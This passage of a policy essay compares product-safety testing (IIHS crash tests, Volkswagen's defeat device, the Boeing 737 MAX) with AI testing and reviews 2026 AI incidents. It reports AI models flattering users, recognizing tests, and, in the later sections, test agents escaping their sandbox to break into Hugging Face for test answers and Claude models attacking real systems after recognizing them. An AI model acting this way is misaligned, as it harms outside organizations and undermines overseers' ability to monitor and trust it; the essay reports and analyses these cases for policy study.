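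Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate that the institute's tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. All three work for the institute. They compare actual deaths with the number they would expect if the share of cars with good ratings had stayed where it was when each test began. This probably overstates the tests' effect, because carmakers would have made some of the improvements anyway, although the researchers tried to exclude the effects of airbags and other required equipment. Still, insurers contributed only $600 million to the institute over the years. Even if the tests saved a tenth as many lives as estimated, the cost was about $124,000 per life, which is very cheap.

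IIHS also discovered a danger that the government's tests had missed. By the late 2000s nearly every new car did well in the existing frontal tests, yet people were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS researchers studied serious crashes of cars with good ratings and found that nearly a quarter involved only a small part of the front end, as when a car clips a tree. Such a crash can miss the strong beams behind the bumper.

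In 2012 the institute began crashing cars at 40 miles per hour into a barrier that struck only the driver's-side quarter of the front. Claims Journal (2012) reported that only 3 of the first 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars earned a good or acceptable rating. The Volvo S60 did well, but the Mercedes-Benz C-Class, the Audi A4 and two Lexus models got the lowest rating. These were expensive cars from brands known for quality, and their owners had no way of knowing about the weakness. Some carmakers may have known more, since FleetOwner noted that a few ran this kind of test at their own proving grounds, although no government in the United States or Europe required such a test.

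Carmakers responded quickly. By 2016, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned good ratings. But the institute had tested only the driver's side. Its engineers took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side, and only one performed well enough for a good rating. The passenger's side of a Toyota RAV4 caved in 13 inches further than the driver's side had, and its door came open. Manufacturers had improved protection on the side that was rated, but this was not exactly cheating, because IIHS had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that helped them improve more cars quickly.

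Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020), in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine*, found the same pattern in the side-impact test. IIHS converts exact measurements, such as how far a door pillar moves inward, into four grades. Results for two of the four measurements studied clearly cluster just on the better side of a grade boundary, because a carmaker gets no credit for doing better than the grade requires.

Designing cars to pass a crash test can also make them safer on the road. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compares driver death rates in frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020, adjusted for vehicle type, vehicle weight and driver characteristics. Drivers of cars rated good in the 2012 small overlap test were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The difference is probably larger in crashes like the one the test simulates, but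 federal crash databases do not contain enough detail to identify those crashes.

Customers noticed too. In a survey reported in IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013), the Volvo dealers who responded said that S60 sales rose 41 percent in the week after the first results. A single week of dealers' reports is much weaker evidence than the Texas registrations. Even so, the institute's president, Adrian Lund, announced that "Safety sells", the opposite of what the industry believed in Ford's day.

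NHTSA's ratings had become outdated by comparison, which counts against the view that only governments can test well. The objection that government testers are slow is well founded in this case. Kulisch (2019), in *Star safety ratings, long helpful to car buyers, now languish*, reported that 98 percent of the vehicles NHTSA tested in 2019 earned four or five stars out of five. National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* calls the rating "a mere participation trophy". IIHS's *Using real-world crash data to develop new crash tests* (2019) points out that the moving barrier in NHTSA's side test dated from the early 1980s, before SUVs and pickups became common. IIHS introduced a taller barrier in 2003.

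But IIHS built on government work. It set standards above a legal minimum that the government already enforced, and its estimate of lives saved relies on NHTSA's census of fatal crashes, the same kind of data that Kahane used to check the government's ratings. The institute is also funded by auto insurers, which lose money when drivers get hurt, so it has less reason to look for harms that never become insurance claims.

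### Harm to people outside the car

A heavier car protects its own occupants but endangers everyone else. Duong and Scott cite earlier research in which an extra 1,000 pounds raised the risk of death in the other car by up to 47 percent, and their own estimate is about 31 percent. Both NHTSA and IIHS leave weight out of their frontal ratings, which are valid only for comparing cars of similar weight. A more complete rating could increase the harm to others by showing buyers that heavier cars are safer for them. Duong and Scott calculate that buyers would then choose cars 7 pounds heavier for every 100 pounds added to the average car on the road, which would initially cost up to $215 million in traffic deaths.

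Exhaust fumes are a purer case, because the buyer gets almost no private benefit from reducing them. Volkswagen sold hundreds of thousands of diesel cars in the United States from 2008 onward and advertised them as clean. Customers could easily tell that the cars were economical and pleasant to drive. Some also cared whether the cars were clean, but none could see how much nitrogen oxide, which damages the lungs, came out of the tailpipe.

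The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on ordinary roads. The researchers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them around California and beyond. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in the California regulator's laboratory.

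The university researchers could publish their results but could not make Volkswagen explain them. The California Air Resources Board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency had that power. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software, but California's engineers tested the cars again and still found too much pollution. The two agencies then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software recognized the laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on only while the test was running. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

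The cars had fooled public testers for about six years, because the test was so predictable that the car's computer could identify it from the speed and the position of the steering wheel. A small private project with a better method found the problem first, but it took the agencies' laboratory and legal powers to prove the cause and stop the sales. Volkswagen eventually paid more than $30 billion in fines, settlements and repairs. Its customers punished it far less, and in 2016, the year after the scandal broke, it overtook Toyota as the world's biggest carmaker by sales.

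### The Boeing 737 MAX

The adoption argument should fit aircraft better than cars. Airlines employ engineers to examine what they buy, a crash can ruin an airline's reputation, and passengers can refuse to board. Yet two new Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Both crashes involved flight-control software called MCAS. It relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the plane's nose down when that sensor indicated that the nose was too high. When the sensor failed, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

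Boeing's customers had unintentionally given it a reason to play down the software. Airlines wanted a plane that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. The US House transportation committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required such training. Neither company wanted a crash, but the saving on training was certain and easy to calculate, while the danger came from a system the buyers barely knew existed.

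The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly it. It had long delegated much of the detailed work to employees of manufacturers such as Boeing, who checked designs on the government's behalf while the company paid their salaries. Delegation makes sense because a modern airliner has far too many parts for a government office to check, and the manufacturer's engineers know them best.

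The official inquiries disagreed about how much delegation was to blame. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not fully understood MCAS. Boeing had made the system more powerful during development, and the information the FAA received was scattered across different documents. The panel also doubted that the FAA had enough experienced specialists. Its Boeing office had about 45 staff to oversee some 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work. The House committee went further in September 2020, blaming both Boeing's concealment and grossly inadequate oversight. For example, Boeing did not tell the FAA that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator when the software activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Another committee, appointed by the Transportation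 Department, defended delegation in January 2020 as part of a system with an excellent safety record.

The defense has some force, because American airlines had become very safe while the FAA was delegating more and more. But a regulator that delegates still needs its own experts to decide which parts of a design it should examine itself. The FAA had treated MCAS as a minor system and left its review to Boeing.

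More expertise would not have prevented every mistake. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the planes could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency had the information it needed, but it only warned pilots and wrongly let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

After the crashes, regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months in the United States, which cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Airlines canceled hundreds of orders, but many later returned to Boeing, partly because Airbus was the only other major supplier of comparable planes and already had years of orders to fill. The prospect of such losses gave Boeing a strong reason to prevent the crashes, but it still failed to notice, or admit, that MCAS was dangerous.

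### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like car buyers before the 1970s, AI buyers can judge how useful a product is but not how it would behave in a rare emergency. AI developers also compete on published test scores, so they are tempted, as carmakers were, to focus on what testers measure. An AI system that helps a criminal attack strangers resembles the Volkswagen diesel, which suited its owner but hurt other people. Any government that relies on developers to test their own models needs the knowledge, which the FAA lacked, to choose what to check itself.

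AI is harder to test in other ways. In *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), the law scholar Kevin Frazier observes that it is easy to buy a Model T and drive it into a wall. Testing a frontier model thoroughly takes a great deal of computing power, which Knight, a former adviser to the US center, says many independent researchers lack. She considers this a reason for government to do some of the work. The West Virginia researchers could also measure Volkswagen's cars on public roads without the company's permission. Outsiders can question a public AI model, but they normally cannot see how millions of other people use it.

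Car designs also change more slowly than AI models. Liu and colleagues note that carmakers substantially redesign a model only about every five years, so IIHS can apply one crash result to several model years. An AI developer may replace its best model within months and can alter the old one without telling anyone. Crash engineers have agreed for decades on how to measure the force on a dummy's chest, whereas Knight says people who test AI disagree about the meaning of even their basic terms. She also argues that tests of an underlying model can't guarantee that the products built on it are safe, because so much depends on who uses them and for what.

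AI tests also lose their value in a worse way than crash tests do. A carmaker that knows exactly where the barrier will hit still has to build a stronger car to pass. But if the answers to an AI test leak into a model's training data, Knight explains, the model can answer every question correctly and then do badly on a slightly different test. Its score improves without any gain in the ability or safety the test was meant to measure. Volkswagen needed engineers to write software that recognized a test, whereas AI models increasingly learn to tell tests from ordinary use without being programmed to.

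AI is easier to test than cars in one respect. Each crash test destroys a car, so testers usually crash only one or two of each kind, whereas AI testers can run a test thousands of times with small variations. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can also correct it for every customer at once.

The largest difference between cars and AI is the supply of accidents to learn from. Kahane needed 396 fatal collisions to show that the government's crash scores tracked the risk of death in real crashes, and IIHS designs new tests by studying how people died in cars that passed the old ones. As with insurance, this approach can work for everyday AI errors but not for AI-assisted pandemics, because even a few would be unacceptable. Aircraft certification is a closer precedent for such dangers, since regulators try to find faults before passengers fly. Certification can still miss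 dangers, as it did when the FAA failed to see what the MCAS flight-control software could do, despite having certified versions of the 737 for half a century.

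## Claude Mythos Preview: a developer that held back its own model

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at breaking into computers. No regulator had to approve the model and no law required Anthropic to hold it back, so the company could have put it on sale as soon as it was ready. This is the best recent example of a developer voluntarily choosing caution over sales.

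Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model whose hacking ability came from its skill at programming and reasoning. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that within a few weeks the company had used the model to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

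Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

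Outsiders could check only part of Anthropic’s account. The company described some flaws that developers had already fixed. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the code, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can confirm that the company wrote it in April. Until then, outsiders have to take its word for how serious the flaw is. Marcus’s *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a skeptic who suspected hype and complained that people were hearing about a powerful model they could not evaluate. The UK’s AI Security Institute did get access, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

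### What the public evidence supported

Two months later, the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It separates two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together and that an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software and building an exploit, a working method of attack that uses the flaw.

Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests, most of them on building exploits, into a single index. The best models' scores had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they had seen results from an early version of Mythos Preview. Several of the tests were also too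 easy to separate the two.

The estimate also gives a rough idea of how much time Anthropic could give defenders. At the same rate of progress, the best models would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026 even without Anthropic's leap. Anthropic said such abilities would soon spread to less careful developers.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations recorded each month. The count was about 2.4 times its 2025 average in April and 3.6 times in May. But Project Glasswing also brought a surge of spending on finding flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones if someone had paid to run them on the same search. The startup AISLE said that some small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognizing a flaw may be easier than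 finding it unaided.

Partners' opinions of the model varied. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, received reports of one minor flaw and four false alarms. They had already used several AI scanners, so there may have been little left to find.

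Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws probably came from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered. The case for keeping the model away from attackers is therefore stronger than the case that defenders needed this particular model. Epoch AI also expected that if such abilities became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks, so Anthropic had good reason to hold the model back.

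### The public release, and what waiting cost

On June 9, only nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Customers still get an answer, so they lose less than they would from a refusal. Anthropic had said in April that it needed better ways to detect and block dangerous outputs, and that it would first try them on a less capable model.

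Such filters can't easily distinguish a security engineer from a thief, since both may ask how to break into the same system. From October, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks. Anthropic decides who qualifies, but if it approved an impostor, the harm would fall mostly on the people whose systems the impostor attacked.

In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a longer delay, saying that the company had held Mythos back for four months for safety (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He was counting from February, when Anthropic finished training a model of this class, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路*). He thought the company had probably given up a good part of a lead of several months. That is a real loss, but not all four months were a sacrifice, because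 any careful developer spends some time testing a new model.

The free use cost Anthropic much less. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including almost $17 billion in the third quarter, according to 凤凰网's *全球史上最大IPO今晚敲钟！诺奖图灵奖得主联名反对* (2026). Even at list price, the $100 million in credits was therefore less than 1 percent of revenue in the first half of the year. Partners that used up their credits could also keep using the model by paying for it.

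Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than 12 times what it had been a year earlier, and by the end of September more than 11,900 businesses were each paying the company over $100,000 a year. The delay did not ruin the company, but as with its earlier growth, it is hard to say how much of this growth came from safety. Project Glasswing advertised both the company's caution and its model, because saying that a model is too dangerous to sell also tells customers how capable it is.

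Amodei lists the delay among safety decisions that he calls very costly commercially. If he is right, the delay is evidence that some executives will give up profit for safety, which is a different claim from the adoption argument. If the delay improved Anthropic's reputation enough to make up for the lost profit, it supports the adoption argument but was not much of a sacrifice. Both are probably partly true, and nobody outside the company has the figures to work out how much Anthropic lost or gained.

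Anthropic also had an unusually strong commercial reason to worry about this danger. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to its models through their cloud services, and attackers using Mythos Preview would have targeted software made by companies like these. Much of the harm would therefore have fallen on Anthropic's business partners and customers, whereas most victims of an AI-assisted pandemic would have no business ties to the developer.

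Amodei thinks job candidates put pressure on developers too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. This is his main example of how a "race to the top" works. The effect is plausible because AI researchers are scarce and can judge a developer's safety work better than most customers can. But he gives no figures, and a practice that attracts researchers may not protect the public.

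Anthropic's rivals had no obligation to hold back similar models. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, which was about as good at hacking as the early version of Mythos Preview, and skeptics pointed out that no cyber catastrophe followed. OpenAI's own program, Daybreak, put more money into finding software flaws. Daybreak is a little evidence for a race to the top, although paying to fix software is easier for a company than delaying its best product.

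### The pause commitments that Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, the same month it finished training the model, Anthropic dropped a promise that might one day have forced it to do something similar. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it had written for itself, had committed it to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance that the risks were under control. The third version instead relied more on publishing information about risks, describing the protections the whole industry would need, and seeking outside reviews.

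Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes Amodei's defense of the change as a need for flexibility. Amodei argues more generally that his strategy is "hugely more effective" when the company practicing it is at the frontier. By that reasoning, a company that stops alone loses influence over its rivals as well as sales. Like his call for the whole industry to slow down, this suggests that a company acting alone can lose too much by being cautious.

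Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, saw the change as a sign that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She thinks Anthropic had always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about present harms, such as fraud and ordinary chatbot errors. The researcher whose resignation set off September's public quarrel judged his former colleagues' motives more kindly. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that they understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would act as responsibly.

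The most prominent attack came on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems, while warning that it could escape human control. They also say the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation." Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the center's first example of a weakened pledge was the February change.

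The signers agree on little else. Some want to stop AI development, while others want to speed it up. They include the Nobel Prize-winning economist Oliver Hart and Geoff Ralston, the investor who argues that profits can drive AI safety.

The signers complain that Anthropic uses "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. This partly supports the adoption argument, since such branding would be pointless if nobody cared about safety. The signers object that people are rewarding a reputation the company does not deserve, which is again the problem of hidden quality. But the statement is only three sentences long, does not mention Mythos Preview, and gives no reason to think that Anthropic's models are more dangerous than its rivals'.

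Investors still ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic had first offered, and the company raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Their orders are weak evidence of what they thought of the charges, because the statement appeared on the day the company set its final price.

Amodei had answered much the same criticism in October. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, had posted a list of nine decisions that he thought a safety-minded company would not make, including the new policy, deals for $500 billion of computing power and a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it.

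Amodei replied with a list of nine decisions, including the Mythos delay, strict filters on biological questions and a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. He defended the policy change, called the computing deals ordinary business, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions on Amodei's list cost the company a lot. But he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, in ways that were not always obvious to the public.

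The two lists are compatible, because a company can delay a product when the danger is plain and still refuse to bind itself in advance. But a customer or government that took Anthropic's caution in April as assurance would be trusting its executives to make the same choice next time, perhaps with a rival closer behind and shareholders to answer to.

### Checking the company's own assessment

Since dropping its pause commitments, Anthropic has depended more on its own published risk assessments. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers several dangers, including misalignment, which the company argues is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It says that its models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely to be present in all situations. If the models are misaligned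 only in some situations, it argues, monitoring and other protections would probably prevent the worst results. Anthropic acknowledges that the models might recognize tests more often, or hide more, than it believes.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter meant to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons, which it had not noticed at the time. It deserves credit for admitting this. But for almost a year a developer that takes pride in such filters was wrong about its own protection, and its customers had no obvious reason to notice.

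The private evaluator METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Good safeguards might still work on a more capable model, but limited ability protects people only until a better model arrives, so a rating that was right in July could be wrong by the following spring.

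Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR based its review, which it called relatively lightweight, entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, although it removed nothing. An evaluator in this position can find weak arguments and missing evidence, but it can't discover a danger that the company has neither noticed nor written down.

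Outside criticism can still change what a developer publishes. In May, METR (2026) criticized the support Anthropic's previous risk report gave for a conclusion about the danger of AI automating AI research. METR expected the company to revise the public text.

METR got far more private data for its next review of the same danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but says those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That is a reasonable aim for a business,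 and a government tester might have to keep the same secrets. Either way, readers have to trust the evaluator's judgment, so it matters who chooses the evaluator and who can overrule it.

Amodei does not think the public should rely on Anthropic's word. In September he wrote of its long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singles out this line as a major concession. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that people who take Amodei's warnings about commercial incentives seriously should stop entrusting him with so much power. By November, Amodei was proposing laws that would require developers to assess their risks and submit to testing and audits.

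## Three kinds of AI failure, and whether customers left

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it saw the danger in advance. According to the adoption argument, when a developer doesn't see a danger, the unsafe product will lose customers and the company will hurry to repair it. Several well-documented failures between April 2025 and October 2026 test that prediction. They differ mainly in who was hurt: ChatGPT's own users, people whose photographs Grok users altered, or outside organizations whose computers AI agents broke into.

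### The chatbot that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the update made it flatter users, a fault researchers call sycophancy. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fueled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse.

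OpenAI corrected the fault quickly, and it is hard to imagine a regulator acting faster. By Sunday, April 27, its staff knew from users' feedback and their own monitoring that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Still, ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, so it could have given a lot of bad advice in even five days.

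OpenAI's decision to launch the update is less encouraging. It had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Before the launch, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But a small group of trial users seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good, although none of the tests used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users, which it later admitted was "the wrong call." It promised to block future launches over such behavior, even when trial users like the model.

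Customers therefore helped cause the problem as well as fix it. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer a few seconds after reading it. A man who quits a steady job because a chatbot called his business plan brilliant will find out much later that the plan was bad, and he may never blame the chatbot.

There is no sign that many users left. Altman said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. OpenAI has not said how many people canceled subscriptions because of the flattery, and the effect of a five-day fault would barely show up in a total that large. The company acted because users complained, and perhaps also because it feared they would leave.

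OpenAI had more trouble retiring GPT-4o than fixing it. In August 2025 it replaced the model with GPT-5, then brought it back for paying customers within days because many of them protested. It permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that a campaign called Keep4o was still demanding the model's return eight months later. One longtime campaigner valued its ability to follow jokes and tone of voice far more than high test scores.

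These customers were probably asking for the riskier product. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that clinicians found fewer undesirable answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in conversations about mental health. But the campaigners wanted GPT-4o for its warmth, and they wanted the repaired version, not the April update. Some people also hate losing software they are used to. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) describes similar complaints in November 2026 about a much newer model.

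In October 2026 the same campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, so that people could run the model without the company's help. He compared this to handing over a finished dish while keeping the recipe secret. Publishing the weights would also let anyone retrain the model to drop its safeguards. The added danger would be small, because GPT-4o is now far behind the best models that people can already download. Publishing a stronger model's weights could create a serious danger, mostly for people outside the campaign.

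### Pictures of people who had never used Grok

Around Christmas 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people so they appeared in bikinis or underwear. The victims were mostly women, and some were children. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* puts the number of sexualized images in the tens of thousands. The nonprofit AI Forensics studied images from posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. More than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly.

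The tool gave users what they asked for, so it worked well from their point of view. The harm was external and fell on the people in the pictures, who had no subscription to cancel.

Grok was posting the images in public, so nobody had to investigate to find the problem. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to respond, according to Compliance Week's *U.K. regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* (2026). On January 12 Ofcom opened a formal investigation that could lead to fines or restrictions on the service. A restriction on Grok took effect across Malaysia the same day, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026). France and India had also condemned the images.

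X first limited image editing to paying users. The company argued that this would help it hold abusers accountable, which is plausible, since paying users are easier to trace. But the restriction also made the tool a subscription benefit. The company did not announce until January 14 that it would stop all users from editing real people into revealing clothing, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images* (2026) reports.

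Musk said that when people trick Grok into doing something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately". By then the images had been spreading for about three weeks. The fix was also incomplete. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes reports that on January 15 people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate pictures of real people in swimwear. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the new limits but kept its investigation open, and Britain's privacy regulator opened its own formal investigation on February 3.

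The order of events suggests that governments mattered more than customers. X took a half measure while regulators were only asking questions, then went much further two days after Ofcom opened a formal investigation. Bad publicity was growing at the same time, so the dates alone can't separate the two causes. The design of the new limits is better evidence. X said in its announcement, quoted by Newswav, that it would block users from generating such images of real people in places where the images are illegal. A company trying to please disgusted customers would have had no reason to limit the block to those places.

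There are no good public figures on how many users or advertisers left because of the images, but investors were not put off. xAI announced on January 6, during the scandal, that it had raised $20 billion, although most of the investors had presumably decided to invest before Christmas.

### Break-ins at outside companies

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with its usual safeguards reduced when its agents escaped the test environment. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and those of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company.

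Hugging Face noticed the intruder, stopped it and announced the attack on July 16, without knowing whose agent it was. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story, says that OpenAI noticed only after someone had alerted the FBI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's discovery to a security alert on July 19. OpenAI connected the alert to Hugging Face on July 20 and disclosed the incident on July 21.

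OpenAI had missed earlier chances. In late May an internal team saw agents communicating with one another and using the internet when they were not supposed to do either. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it paused part of the training of its newest models, kept its largest planned training run on hold, moved staff to security and safety work, and delayed its next major model, Astra. These were major sacrifices for a company in a close race. OpenAI also published a long technical account of its mistakes. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

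OpenAI had to satisfy governments as well as customers. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) notes that the company was seeking the US government's approval to release its most powerful model. Alabama's attorney general later subpoenaed OpenAI.

OpenAI also invited METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to investigate, but chose what they could look at. Fortune (2026) reported that their review covered only July 7 to 13, which left out the May and June warnings and most of the break-in at OpenAI itself. In September, Fortune (2026) described another episode, involving a German wiki, that OpenAI had apparently not disclosed.

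OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations since April. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the contractor that built the tests had left the connection live. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful software that Claude had published ran on 15 real computers.

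Anthropic suspended all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it found the first signs of trouble. The two victims it had been able to contact by the time of its report had noticed nothing, and might never have known without its voluntary disclosure. The episode is also a small example of a race to the top, since one developer's openness led a rival to look for the same fault. Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

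At first Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That was a reasonable defense, because attacking a system is less of an alignment failure when the model has been told that everything around it is fictional. One model even stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real. But an older model kept going in all four runs where it recognized a real company's systems.

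Anthropic's judgment was harsher in its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). When its researchers replayed one episode with clearer signs that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked. Anthropic now called the models' actions misaligned, but maintained that such actions were unlikely in ordinary use. The report also added a fourth break-in, from January, that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

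### The false murder tip

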